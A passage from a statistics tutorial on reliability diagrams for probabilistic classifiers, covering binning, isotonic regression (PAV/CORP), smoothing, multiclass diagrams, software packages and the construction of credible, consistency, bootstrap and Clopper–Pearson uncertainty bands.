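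With n cases in m equal-count bins, the variance of each bin's observed frequency grows like m/n, while the squared error from grouping different predictions together shrinks like 1/m². Their sum is smallest when m is proportional to the cube root of n. Setting m to the cube root of n, rounded up, gives 5 bins for 92 cases, 10 for 1,000 and 22 for 10,000.

If the number of bins stays at ten as the data set grows, some error remains that more data cannot remove. Suppose half the cases in a bin have a prediction of 0.42, the other half have 0.58, and the event happens 50% of the time in both halves. The bin's point is on the diagonal, at (0.50, 0.50), although every prediction in the bin is off by 0.08.

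### How much the bins can change the picture

In *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021) show how much a reliability curve can depend on the number of bins. They used daily forecasts of the chance of rain in Niamey, Niger, for the 92 days from July to September 2016. For a method that statistically corrects the output of a leading weather model, they drew the diagram with 9, 10 and 11 equal-width bins and got three drastically different curves. The ten-bin curve has a sharp upward spike, which they attribute to overfitting in a sparsely filled bin.

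Ten bins leave about nine cases each, so one more rainy day moves a point by 0.11. Changing from nine bins to ten also moves every edge between bins, which puts some cases near the edges into different bins.

Even the rule for cases exactly on an edge can matter. Take ten cases with these predictions and outcomes:

| Prediction | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
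|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With five equal-width bins, the predictions 0.20, 0.40 and 0.60 fall on edges. One can put them in the bin above or the bin below:

| Bin | Events if edge cases go up | Events if edge cases go down |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 3 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
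| 0.6 to 0.8 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 1 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

The first curve never falls. The second starts at one third, drops to zero and climbs to one, from the same ten cases.

Dimitriadis and colleagues found that equal-count bins remain unstable, typically because several cases share the same prediction at the boundary between bins. Shared predictions are common in weather forecasting, where the probability is often the fraction of an ensemble's runs that produce rain. Instability can occur even with a large data set. Because the choice of bins is arbitrary, an analyst can also, deliberately or not, choose bins that make the model look better calibrated.

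### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression lets the data set the bins. Put the cases in order of their predictions and call their outcomes y₁, y₂, …, yₙ. The method finds the values c₁, c₂, …, cₙ that minimise

Σ (yᵢ − cᵢ)², subject to c₁ ≤ c₂ ≤ … ≤ cₙ.

The curve must rise or stay level as the predicted probability increases. Without this constraint, the best fit would copy the outcomes and zigzag between 0 and 1.

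The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm (PAV), which dates from 1955, solves this exactly. It starts with every case as its own block. Whenever a block has a higher event frequency than the block to its right, PAV merges the two and gives the merged block its overall event frequency. It then checks the merged block against its neighbours on both sides. It stops when no blocks are out of order.

For the ten cases above, this takes three merges:

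| Prediction | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After merge 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After merge 2 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After merge 3 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first violation is at 0.20 and 0.30, where an event comes before a non-event. The best non-decreasing fit to this pair is 1/2 for both, so they merge into a block. The block's value is higher than the 0 at 0.40, so that case joins it. The block now has one event in three cases, which gives 1/3, not the average of 1/2 and 0. The last violation is at 0.55 and 0.60, which merge to 1/2. This is above the 1/3 on the left and below the 1 on the right, so the algorithm stops.

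Cases with identical predictions need to be grouped into one block before the algorithm starts, because otherwise the fitted values depend on how the software sorted them. For example, if an event and a non-event both have a prediction of 0.5, the algorithm fits 0 to the non-event and 1 to the event when the non-event comes first, but 1/2 to each when the event comes first.

Dimitriadis and colleagues plot the final values against the predictions and join them with straight lines. They call this a CORP reliability diagram, for consistent, optimally binned, reproducible and PAV-based. The flat stretches are the bins. In the ten-case example they run from 0.05 to 0.10, 0.20 to 0.40, 0.55 to 0.60 and 0.70 to 0.95. The height of each is its event frequency, as in a binned diagram, but the analyst doesn't choose the edges, because a new bin starts only where the data support a higher frequency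 than before.

In the Niamey data, one of the forecasts is the share of the 52 runs of the European weather centre's ensemble that produced rain. When 9 to 20 runs produced rain (a forecast of 17% to 38%), it rained on 12.5% of days. When 21 to 42 runs did (40% to 81%), it rained on 48.1% of days. Within each range, the data gave no evidence that rain was more likely when the forecast was higher.

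The PAV curve also minimizes the Brier score, log loss and every other proper score among all non-decreasing curves, so the user does not need to choose a score. This is guaranteed only for the cases used to draw the curve, and a different curve may correct new cases better.

### How accurate the isotonic curve is

Dimitriadis and colleagues compared the methods in simulations. They drew predictions from three distributions: one uniform, one leaning towards high values, and one with most predictions near zero. The predictions took 10 or 50 distinct values or varied continuously. Outcomes followed the predicted probabilities, so the true curve was the diagonal. Samples ranged from 128 to 8,192 cases, and each setting was repeated 1,000 times. The competing methods used 5, 10 or 50 fixed bins, or equal-count bins whose number grew with the sixth root, cube root or square root of the sample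 size.

Isotonic regression had a smaller mean squared error than every alternative at every sample size. Its advantage was largest when the predictions were unevenly spread and took many distinct values, as they do in most machine learning models. In further simulations, the only exception was a nearly horizontal true curve, for which using very few bins did slightly better. Using so few bins did particularly badly in almost every other case.

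The true curve always rose in these simulations, which favors isotonic regression (PAV) because it assumes a rising curve. The result is still useful, since most classifiers rank cases at least roughly in the right order. In theory, the errors of PAV and cube-root equal-count binning both shrink like n^(−2/3) when predictions are continuous. PAV has a smaller error at realistic sample sizes, and it doesn't require choosing the number of bins.

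A reproducible curve can still be noisy. If the case at 0.95 in the example had been a non-event, the last three values would be 2/3 instead of 1. The diagram therefore needs an uncertainty band.

The curve starts at exactly 0 if the case with the lowest prediction is a non-event. That case's block has a frequency of 0, and no block can be lower, so it never merges. Likewise, the curve ends at exactly 1 if the case with the highest prediction is an event. If a calibrated classifier's lowest prediction is 0.2, its curve therefore has an 80% chance of starting at 0, well below the diagonal. In a large sample this usually affects only a small share of the cases, but it can be noticeable on the plot.

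### When the true curve falls

Isotonic regression assumes that the event frequency never falls as the prediction rises. This assumption is harmless when testing whether a classifier is calibrated, because a calibrated classifier's curve is the diagonal, which always rises. It matters when the classifier is miscalibrated and one wants to know how.

Suppose a model predicts risks of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 for three groups of 100 patients, and 40, 30 and 20 patients in those groups have the event. The model ranks the groups in reverse order of their event rates. The pool-adjacent-violators (PAV) algorithm merges them and draws a flat line at 0.30, which crosses the diagonal at the middle group. More patients would not show the reversed ranking, because PAV would still merge the groups.

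The same thing can happen in an ordinary regression. A guide to calibration plots from Stan, a Bayesian modelling software project, simulates 600 cases with one predictor x drawn from a standard normal distribution. The true log-odds are −0.5 + 1.2x + 0.9x², but the fitted model leaves out the x² term. It therefore predicts low probabilities for very negative values of x, where the event is common.

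On this model's true calibration curve, the event happens 67% of the time when the prediction is about 0.21. The frequency falls to 29% at a prediction of about 0.41 and rises after that. With unlimited data, PAV would draw a flat line at about 0.36 from the lowest predictions up to about 0.52, a range that covers nearly half the cases. The diagram would still show that the model is miscalibrated, since the line is far from the diagonal at both ends. But it would suggest that the model cannot tell these cases apart, when the model gives its lowest predictions to some of the most likely events.

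A binned curve drawn alongside would reveal the problem. With nine equal-count bins of about 67 cases each, the expected event frequency is 0.53 in the lowest bin and 0.29 in the third. Each frequency has a standard error of about 0.06, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. No recalibration that preserves the order of the predictions can fix such a drop, so the model itself needs repair.

Most dips in real data are less meaningful. In a follow-up paper, *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023) observe that raw event frequencies rarely rise without a dip, and that practitioners routinely dismiss the dips as artefacts. They also describe a compromise by Roelofs and colleagues, who use equal-count bins and choose the largest number of bins that still gives a rising curve. Like isotonic regression, this method assumes the true curve never falls,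 so it hides the same errors.

### Smoothed curves

Kernel smoothing makes no assumption about the direction of the curve. The estimate at a prediction p is a weighted average of all the outcomes, with more weight on cases whose predictions are close to p:

c(p) = Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(−(p − pᵢ)² / 2h²).

The bandwidth h sets how quickly the weights fall off. For the ten cases above, h = 0.1 gives estimates of 0.37 at a prediction of 0.20, 0.20 at 0.35, and 0.52 at 0.55, so the curve dips where PAV draws a flat line at 1/3. With h = 0.3, the estimates at 0.20 and 0.35 are 0.32 and 0.39, and the dip disappears. The bandwidth thus causes the same problem as the number of bins, because an analyst can choose it to show or hide the dip.

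Smoothing is worth the trouble of tuning in two situations. The first is when there is reason to suspect that the model ranks some cases wrongly, for instance because it omits a known interaction or performs poorly in a subgroup. The second is when the sample is large and someone needs the event frequency near a particular threshold. An isotonic curve may jump there at a point that depends on a few cases, while the true curve is probably smooth. If it is, the squared error of a well-tuned kernel estimate shrinks like n^(−4/5), faster than the n^(−2/3) of isotonic regression. For routine checks on a few hundred cases, isotonic regression is the better default because it has no setting to tune.

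Kernel estimates are least accurate near 0 and 1, where a prediction has neighbours on only one side. They also work poorly when most predictions are tiny, because a bandwidth of 0.1 smooths together risks as different as 0.001 and 0.05. Smoothing on the log-odds scale helps with both problems. Another option is a generalised additive model, which regresses the outcome on a flexible smooth function of the prediction and is the default in the R package pmcalibration.

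### Three or more classes

With more than two classes, the simplest approach is to draw one diagram per class. For class B, the prediction is the probability of B, the outcome is 1 if the case belongs to B and 0 otherwise, and everything else stays the same. With two classes, the second diagram is the first rotated 180 degrees, so one is enough.

Säilynoja and colleagues use a model with three classes, A, B and C, to show why it is worth drawing a diagram for each class. A bar chart of the predicted and observed number of cases in each class showed nothing wrong. Such charts are almost useless for checking calibration, since even a model that predicts the overall class frequencies for every case will match the totals. The per-class diagrams showed good calibration for A but overconfident predictions for B and C, which the model was confusing with each other.

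With hundreds of classes, there are too many diagrams to inspect. Säilynoja and colleagues suggest computing a miscalibration number for each class and drawing diagrams only for the worst-calibrated classes. One can also draw a single diagram using only the most probable class in each prediction, with its probability on the horizontal axis and the frequency of correct answers on the vertical.

If the classes have an order, such as mild, moderate, severe and fatal, Säilynoja and colleagues recommend cumulative probabilities. If a patient's predicted probabilities are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the cumulative probabilities are 0.4 for at worst mild, 0.7 for at worst moderate and 0.9 for at worst severe. The probability of at worst fatal is always 1, so four classes need three diagrams and M classes need M − 1. These diagrams suit decisions about ordered outcomes, which usually depend on whether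 a case is beyond some level. With only three classes, they add nothing to the diagrams for the individual classes, because the first is the diagram for the lowest class and the second is the diagram for the highest class, rotated.

In their example, two models of a five-level outcome both matched the observed totals, but one had S-shaped cumulative diagrams, a sign of underconfidence, and turned out to contain a programming error.

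### Software

The R package *reliabilitydiag* (Dimitriadis and Jordan, 2022) draws the CORP diagram. The current version, 0.2.1, dates from June 2022. It takes one probability per case, so for a Bayesian model the user can supply the posterior means. It also returns a table of the bins that PAV found, with the number of cases, the lowest and highest prediction, and the event frequency in each. The package includes the Niamey forecasts, so readers can redraw their diagrams.

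Stan's plotting package for R gained calibration plots in *bayesplot 1.16.0*, released on 25 August 2026. The main function, `ppc_calibration()`, has versions for subgroups and for leave-one-out predictions. According to Stan's guide, when the user supplies posterior draws of the probabilities, the function fits a PAV curve to each draw and plots the average. This average differs from the PAV curve of the posterior means, and it would keep the tilt shown in the coin example. For models with a parameter per patient or hospital, a PAV curve of the posterior means is safer.

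In Python, the ArviZ library for exploring Bayesian models draws PAV calibration plots with `plot_ppc_pava`, a function in its *arviz-plots* package (version 1.3.2, released in September 2026). A companion function, `plot_ppc_pava_residuals`, plots the gap between the PAV estimate and the prediction against one of the model's inputs, which can show where in the data the miscalibration arises.

The machine learning library scikit-learn draws binned curves, by default with five equal-width bins whatever the sample size. The latest version listed on pepy.tech is 1.9.1, of 10 September 2026. According to the development documentation for *CalibrationDisplay*, version 1.10 will add a cube-root rule for the number of bins, and version 1.12 will change the default to equal-count bins. The same code will then draw a different curve from the same predictions, so it is wise to set the number of bins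 and the binning method explicitly. To draw an isotonic curve instead, one can fit the library's `IsotonicRegression` to the predictions and outcomes and plot the fitted values.

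## Adding an uncertainty band to the curve

Suppose a model gives 20 patients predicted probabilities that average 0.80, and 13 of them have the event. The point on the reliability diagram is at a height of 0.65, well below the diagonal, but with only 20 cases the gap could be due to chance. If 130 of 200 patients had the event, the point would be in the same place, but chance would be a poor explanation for the gap.

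An uncertainty band around the reliability curve covers the event frequencies that are plausible given the data. A band around the diagonal instead covers the curves that a calibrated classifier would produce by chance.

### A credible interval for each bin

The simplest Bayesian method treats the event frequency in each bin as one unknown number. With a uniform prior, k events in n cases give the posterior distribution

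Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1).

For 13 events in 20 cases, the posterior for the true frequency is Beta(14, 8), with a mean of 0.64 and a 95% credible interval of about 0.43 to 0.82. The posterior probability that the true frequency is above 0.80 is about 4%. For 130 events in 200 cases, the posterior is Beta(131, 71) and the interval is about 0.58 to 0.71, which is about a third as wide.

The uniform prior has the same effect as adding two cases, one event and one non-event. This hardly matters in the bins above, but it does when events are rare. Suppose 50 patients have a predicted risk of 1% and none has the event. The posterior mean is 1/52, or 1.9%, nearly double the prediction. The usual 95% interval, which cuts 2.5% from each end of the posterior, runs from 0.05% to 7.0%, so it excludes zero even though no patient had the event. The highest-density interval, the shortest that holds 95% of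 the posterior, runs from 0 to 5.7% and is the better choice here.

A uniform prior is better for checking a model than a prior that favours the model's own prediction, because the latter partly assumes that the prediction being tested is right. For example, a Beta(8, 2) prior is centred on 0.80 and carries as much weight as ten cases. It moves the interval for the 20-case bin to 0.53–0.85, which makes the model look better than it did with the uniform prior. In the 200-case bin, the two priors give almost the same interval.

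Intervals can be very wide in sparse bins, even when the data set is large. Nyberg and Klami (2021), in *Reliably Calibrated Isotonic Regression*, put a Beta interval on each bin that isotonic regression (PAV) found in data on online shoppers. The data covered 200,000 visitors, 4.8% of whom made the decision the model was meant to predict. Fitting the curve to two thirds of the visitors produced 45 bins, and the widest interval spanned more than 0.8. In data like these, PAV tends to make its smallest bins at the highest predictions, where the shop most wants to know the probability.

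Nyberg and Klami merge the bin with the widest interval into one of its neighbours, choosing the merge that reduces discrimination least, and repeat this until no interval exceeds a chosen width. With width limits from 0.1 to 0.3, the AUC on test data fell by less than 0.004% and the Brier score rose by less than 0.03%. Merging makes sense when someone will use the curve to correct predictions. On a diagram, merging would hide the wide intervals over sparse bins, which are useful information.

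PAV bins also cause a subtler problem, because the algorithm uses the outcomes to choose them. In the ten-case example from the previous section, the top bin holds three events in three cases, which gives Beta(4, 1) and an interval of 0.40 to 0.99. The bin starts where it does because the case just below it was a non-event. PAV picks the stretch of top predictions with the highest event frequency, so the top bin's frequency tends to be too high, and for the same reason the bottom bin's tends to be too low. The Beta interval does not account for this selection, so it is safer on bins that the analyst fixed before seeing the outcomes.

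### Credible bands for a rising curve

Separate intervals for each bin ignore the assumption that the calibration curve rises. A Bayesian version of isotonic regression can use it:

1. Fix the bins, for example as equal-count bins.
2. Draw one frequency for each bin from its Beta posterior.
3. Apply PAV to the drawn frequencies, weighting each bin by its number of cases.
4. Repeat several thousand times, and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results in each bin.

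If a draw gives 0.72 to one bin and 0.60 to the next, and the two bins are the same size, PAV replaces both values with 0.66. Each bin's estimate therefore uses information from its neighbours.

Groeneboom and Jongbloed (2023), in *Credible intervals and bootstrap confidence intervals in monotone regression*, analysed a method of this kind for continuous outcomes, with normal distributions in place of Beta distributions. As the sample grows, the coverage of its 95% credible intervals approaches about 96.3%, slightly too high. In their simulations, coverage reached that level only with very large samples, such as 20,000 cases, and was too low with 1,000 cases or fewer. They attribute the low coverage to the equal-width bins, because the method treats a rising curve as flat within each bin.

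Allikivi and Kull (2019), in *Non-Parametric Bayesian Isotonic Calibration*, instead put the prior on whole rising curves made of straight segments and approximate the posterior mean curve by random sampling. On average, this mean curve gave better calibrated probabilities than isotonic regression, which they found to be overconfident. The sampled curves could also supply a credible band, although Allikivi and Kull's aim was to correct predictions.

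### Consistency bands

A consistency band shows how far the reliability curve would stray from the diagonal if the classifier were calibrated. The method comes from Bröcker and Smith, who used it for binned diagrams, and Dimitriadis and colleagues adapted it to the PAV curve in their CORP paper:

1. Keep every case's predicted probability.
2. Draw a new outcome for each case, with its predicted probability as the chance of an event.
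3. Compute the reliability curve for the new outcomes.
4. Repeat, perhaps 1,000 times, and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the curves at each prediction.

In one redraw of the ten cases, events might occur at 0.30, 0.55, 0.70, 0.85 and 0.95. The PAV curve is then 0 for the first three cases, 1/2 for the next four and 1 for the last three.

The calculation for a single fixed bin needs no simulation. If 20 patients each have a true risk of 0.80, the number of events follows a binomial distribution whose 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are 12 and 19. The range is 0.60 to 0.95, which includes the observed 0.65. If the model is calibrated, 13 or fewer events would occur about 9% of the time. With 200 patients, the range is 149 to 171 events, or 0.745 to 0.855, and the observed 0.65 is far below it.

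In this example the credible interval and the consistency band agree. The credible interval around 0.65 contains 0.80 in the smaller bin and excludes it in the larger one. The two methods can disagree in borderline cases because the credible interval uses the spread of outcomes at the frequencies that fit the data, while the consistency band uses the spread at the predicted frequency.

The consistency band also accounts for PAV's tendency to start the curve at exactly 0. The redrawn curves start at 0 equally often, so the band extends down to 0 there and a start at 0 does not look like miscalibration.

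With large samples, thousands of PAV fits take a long time, and a formula can replace the simulation. If the predictions vary continuously, the error of the PAV curve for a calibrated classifier follows a known distribution, named after Herman Chernoff, when n is large. The half-width of the 95% band at prediction p is then approximately

(4p(1 − p) / (n·g(p)))^(1/3),

where g(p) is the density of the predictions at p. With 1,000 predictions spread evenly between 0 and 1, the half-width is 0.10 at p = 0.5 and 0.09 at p = 0.8. Halving the band takes eight times as many cases. If the predictions take only a few distinct values, the band shrinks with the square root of n instead, so four times as many cases are enough.

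The R package *reliabilitydiag* selects the method automatically. It redraws outcomes when there are at most 1,000 cases, or at most 5,000 cases with no more than 50 per distinct prediction. Otherwise it uses the large-sample formulas.

All of this assumes independent outcomes. Suppose the 200 patients come from ten hospitals with 20 patients each, and outcomes within a hospital have a correlation of 0.05. The variance of the observed frequency is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95 times as large, the same as it would be with 103 independent patients. The band should therefore be 1.4 times as wide as the standard method makes it. Weather forecasts have the same problem when outcomes on consecutive days are correlated.

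### Consistency bands from posterior predictive draws

The method above treats each prediction as a fixed number. Säilynoja and colleagues describe a version for Bayesian models that also accounts for uncertainty about the parameters. Their curve still uses the posterior means, but the band comes from data sets simulated from the posterior predictive distribution. To simulate each data set, they draw one set of parameters from the posterior, use it to compute every case's probability, and then draw the outcomes. The band covers the middle 95% of the PAV curves of these simulated outcomes.

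This band is wider than the one from independent redrawing, because all the cases in a simulated data set share the same parameters. If a draw happens to have a high intercept, every case's probability is too high at once, and averaging over more cases does not remove the error. Suppose all n cases in a bin share one probability, with posterior mean m and posterior variance V. Independent redrawing gives the observed frequency a variance of m(1 − m)/n. Posterior predictive draws give it a variance of

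m(1 − m)/n + V(1 − 1/n).

The added term does not shrink as n grows. With m = 0.80 and a posterior standard deviation of 0.05, the standard deviations of the bin's frequency are as follows.

| Cases in the bin | Independent redrawing | Posterior predictive draws |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.089 | 0.102 |
| 200 | 0.028 | 0.057 |
| 2,000 | 0.009 | 0.051 |

With 20 cases the choice between the two bands hardly matters, but with 2,000 the posterior predictive band is more than five times as wide. The two bands are the same if every case has its own separate parameter, as the coins did in the section on choosing a probability, because each simulated outcome is then an independent event with the posterior mean as its probability.

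The two bands can lead to opposite conclusions. In the first section, a one-parameter model trained on 20 patients predicted 0.45 for everyone, and about 30% of 10,000 test patients had the event. Independent redrawing gives a band of about 0.445 to 0.464, which excludes 0.30, so the prediction is clearly miscalibrated. Posterior predictive draws give a band of about 0.26 to 0.66, which contains 0.30. Both results are correct, because the plotted probability is wrong but an error of that size was plausible under the model's posterior. The narrow band is the right one for someone who will act on the plotted probabilities, and the wide one is for checking whether the model's assumptions conflict with the data.

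Säilynoja and colleagues illustrate the method with a study of cockroaches in city apartments, where the event is catching at least one roach in the traps. A standard regression model for counts was underconfident about apartments with no roaches. When they added a separate model for the chance of catching none, the curve stayed inside the 95% band and the predictions covered a wider range.

Both the curve and this band require held-out outcomes. With training outcomes, the curve deviates less than the band allows for, so a poorly calibrated model can appear well calibrated.

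### Confidence bands by resampling

A confidence band around the reliability curve should contain the calibration curve at a stated rate over repeated samples. The standard way to build one is the bootstrap, which recomputes the curve on many data sets generated from the original. One version draws n cases with replacement from the original n. CORP's version keeps the predictions and draws new outcomes, using the height of the PAV curve as each case's probability of a positive outcome. In both versions, the band's limits at each prediction are percentiles of the recomputed curves.

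If we keep the 20-case bin fixed, the bootstrap repeatedly draws 20 outcomes, each with a 0.65 probability of being an event. The middle 95% of the results runs from 9 to 17 events, or 0.45 to 0.85, close to the credible interval of 0.43 to 0.82. The bootstrap is sound for a fixed bin, but theory and simulation seem to disagree about whether it is sound for a PAV curve, where the bins change with each new data set.

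In theory, the bootstrap is inconsistent, meaning that the distribution of its errors does not approach the distribution of the real errors, however large the sample. *Bootstrapping the Grenander estimator* (2008) proves this for a close relative of PAV that estimates a decreasing density. *Inconsistency of bootstrap* (2010) extends the result to samples drawn from the fitted curve, and *Nonparametric Shape-restricted Regression* (2017) explains that the result also holds for isotonic regression, whether one resamples cases or draws new outcomes around the PAV curve.

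The bootstrap fails because of the shape of the PAV curve. PAV's error depends on how steeply the true curve rises nearby, but the PAV curve is a staircase, flat except for occasional jumps, so a bootstrap that treats it as the truth uses the wrong slope. More data does not help, because the steps narrow only as fast as the stretch of cases that PAV pools. *Bootstrap-Assisted Inference for Generalized Grenander-type Estimators* (2023) finds that the wrong slope is the only source of the failure, and that replacing the jagged part with a better estimate makes the bootstrap valid.

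The CORP simulations look more reassuring. Dimitriadis and colleagues used simulated data like those in the previous section to measure how often their 90% bands contained the true curve. Coverage was generally accurate or slightly too high for both consistency and confidence bands, especially in large samples.

These findings are compatible because an inconsistent bootstrap can still have nearly the right coverage. Groeneboom and Jongbloed found that coverage approaches 96.3% both for the Bayesian intervals above and for percentile intervals from a bootstrap that resamples cases, averages them in narrow bins and then applies PAV. Their result does not apply to CORP's bootstrap, which redraws outcomes from the PAV curve.

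The CORP simulations also tested only calibrated classifiers, for which the true curve is the diagonal, but a confidence band is most useful when a classifier is miscalibrated. The reported coverage was an average over all predictions, so high coverage in one region could offset low coverage in another. Some settings had only 10, 20 or 50 distinct predictions, where the theoretical objection is weaker because many cases share each value.

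The proof does not apply to the consistency band, whose redraws come from the diagonal. Under the assumption of calibration, the diagonal is smooth and known exactly, so the simulated curves have the right distribution at any sample size. This is a good reason to prefer the consistency band when the only question is whether the classifier is calibrated.

When someone needs a confidence band from continuous predictions, the best-supported repair is to smooth the curve before resampling. Groeneboom and Jongbloed (2023), in *Confidence intervals in monotone regression*, proved that this works for pointwise intervals. For yes-or-no outcomes the steps would be:

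1. Smooth the PAV curve with a kernel.
2. Draw a new outcome for each case, using the smoothed curve as its probability.
3. Compute the PAV curve of the new outcomes, and record its height minus that of the smoothed curve at each prediction.
4. Repeat, and subtract the 97.5th and 2.5th percentiles of these differences from the original PAV curve.

If the curve is at 0.65 and the differences run from −0.10 to 0.08, the interval is 0.57 to 0.75. In Groeneboom and Jongbloed's simulations, coverage was close to 95% even with 100 cases, while the Bayesian intervals' coverage was still far off. But their outcomes were continuous, with a noise variance of 0.01. A yes-or-no outcome with probability 0.5 has a variance of 0.25, so a reliability curve would need far more cases for the same precision. *Generative modeling for the bootstrap* (2026) notes that a full proof for the smoothed bootstrap in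 isotonic regression still seemed to be missing, and proposes drawing the new data from a generative model instead.

Another repair is to resample far fewer than n cases each time, which is valid in theory but adds a setting to choose.

### Why a calibrated model often leaves a pointwise band

All the bands so far are pointwise. A 95% pointwise band has a 5% chance of error at each prediction, but people usually look at the whole curve and notice wherever it leaves the band.

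If a perfectly calibrated model has ten separate bins, each with a 5% chance of falling outside its range, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. With 20 bins the chance is 64%, and with ten bins and a 90% band, the level used in the CORP paper, it is 65%. Small bins fall outside their ranges less often because event counts are whole numbers. The 20-case bin's range of 12 to 19 events has a probability of 97.8% rather than 95%, and ten bins with that probability would have a 20% chance of at least one falling outside.

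A PAV curve has no fixed bins, and neighbouring points usually share a block, so they tend to fall outside the band together. The number of roughly independent stretches of the curve grows with the cube root of the sample size. With more data, a calibrated model's curve is therefore more likely to leave a pointwise band somewhere, even though the band is narrower.

The simplest correction divides the 5% error rate evenly among the bins. With ten bins, each gets a 99.5% range, and the chance that a calibrated classifier has any bin outside its range is at most 5%. The range widens from 0.60–0.95 to 0.50–1.00 for the 20-case bin, and from about 0.75–0.86 to 0.72–0.88 for the 200-case bin.

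For a PAV curve, the analyst can also use the redraws from the pointwise consistency band to build a simultaneous one. The analyst widens the percentiles, for example from 2.5 and 97.5 to 0.5 and 99.5, until 95% of the redrawn curves stay inside the band along their whole length. This takes more redraws, because extreme percentiles are hard to estimate from 1,000 curves.

### Simultaneous bands with a guarantee

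Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues (2022) built a simultaneous confidence band without resampling in *Honest calibration assessment for binary outcome predictions*. The band uses the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard interval for a proportion that dates from 1934. The upper limit is the highest true frequency at which the probability of seeing the observed number of events or fewer is at least a chosen value δ. The lower limit is the lowest true frequency at which the probability of seeing the observed number or more is at least δ. With δ at 2.5% for each limit, 13 events in 20 cases give an interval of 0.41 to 0.85.

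The band comes from applying these limits to many blocks of cases:

1. Sort the cases by prediction and take any block of consecutive cases.
2. Compute the block's upper and lower limits from its number of events.
3. Apply the upper limit to every prediction at or below the block's lowest one, and the lower limit to every prediction at or above its highest.
4. Repeat for every possible block. At each prediction, keep the lowest upper limit and the highest lower limit.

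The third step assumes that the calibration curve rises. Every case in the block then has at least as high a chance of an event as the block's lowest-scoring case, so if the block has few events, neither that case nor any case with a lower score can have a high probability of an event.

N distinct predictions give N(N + 1)/2 blocks with two limits each, so setting δ to 0.05/(N² + N) keeps the chance of any error below 5%. This holds for any sample size and any rising calibration curve, provided the outcomes are independent.

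This makes the band wider. With 1,000 distinct predictions, δ is about one in 20 million, so a block of 200 cases with 130 events has limits of about 0.46 and 0.81, compared with 0.58 and 0.72 for a single Clopper–Pearson interval. If the model predicted about 0.80 for these cases, this block alone would not show that the model is miscalibrated. Dimitriadis and colleagues say that a useful band needs at least 5,000 cases.

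In their simulations, with five shapes of curve and 512 to 32,768 cases, the average coverage of the 95% bands was above 99.8% wherever the true curve rose. In 162 of the 192 settings it was exactly 100%. The bands are wider than they need to be because the correction treats each block as a separate chance of error, even though many of the blocks overlap almost completely. An earlier band by Nattino and colleagues, which assumes a particular formula for the curve, rarely had the right coverage when the formula was wrong.

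This method works well on very large data sets. Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues modelled the risk of low birth weight from 3.9 million US births in 2017, keeping a million for testing. At a predicted risk of 5%, their best model's 95% band ran from 4.6% to 6.7%, and the band contained the diagonal everywhere. The common Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which compares predicted and observed counts in bins, rejected the same model with a p-value of essentially zero. With a million cases, that test can detect errors too small to matter, whereas the band shows how large the errors could be.

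A second model, which treated the week of gestation as a simple continuous variable, produced a band whose upper limit fell below its lower limit for predictions between 0.1% and 2.7%. If the true curve were rising, the limits would cross like this at most 5% of the time, so the crossing is evidence that the curve falls there. The PAV curve alone would have shown only a flat stretch. The R package *calibrationband* computes these bands. To save time, it can use only blocks with edges on a fine grid, such as multiples of 0.001, which also narrows the band except where the curve is very steep.

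### Choosing a band

Different bands often lead to the same conclusion about calibration. In *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, Dimitriadis and colleagues drew both a consistency band and a Clopper–Pearson band for four sets of daily solar flare forecasts. The forecasts from the US and Korean weather agencies looked well calibrated with both bands, while those from a Belgian observatory and Trinity College Dublin were clearly miscalibrated. Dimitriadis and colleagues use consistency bands by default because the usual question is whether chance alone could explain the gap between the curve and the diagonal.

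That default suits most diagrams with a few hundred or a few thousand cases. But a small test set gives a wide band, and almost any classifier's curve can stay inside it. To argue that a classifier is well calibrated, one needs a band around the curve itself and enough cases to make that band narrow.

In the table, only the Clopper–Pearson band is simultaneous. The others are pointwise in their standard form.

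| Band | Assumption | Centre | Question answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credible interval per bin | Bins fixed in advance, a prior on each bin's frequency | Observed frequency, moved slightly towards the prior | Where does this bin's event frequency probably lie? |
| Credible band for a rising curve | The same, and a curve that never falls | Bayesian estimate of the curve | Where does the calibration curve probably lie at this prediction? |
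| Consistency band, independent redrawing | The plotted probabilities are right | Diagonal | Could a calibrated classifier's curve stray this far by chance? |
| Consistency band, posterior predictive draws | The model is right, with parameters as uncertain as its posterior | Diagonal | Are these outcomes plausible under the fitted model as a whole? |
| Confidence band by resampling | A rising curve, and bootstrap errors that resemble the real ones, which requires smoothing if predictions are continuous | Reliability curve | Which event frequencies at this prediction are compatible with the data? |
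| Clopper–Pearson band | A rising curve | Reliability curve | Which whole calibration curves are compatible with the data? |

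## Reading the diagram

The curve is the most prominent part of a reliability diagram, but it is hard to interpret alone. A good order of reading is:

1. Check the axes to find out which event the probabilities are for.
2. Look at the histogram to see where the predictions lie.
3. Compare the curve with the diagonal.
4. Use the band to judge whether chance could explain the gap.
5. Go back to the part of the curve where someone will act on the predictions.

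### The axes and the histogram

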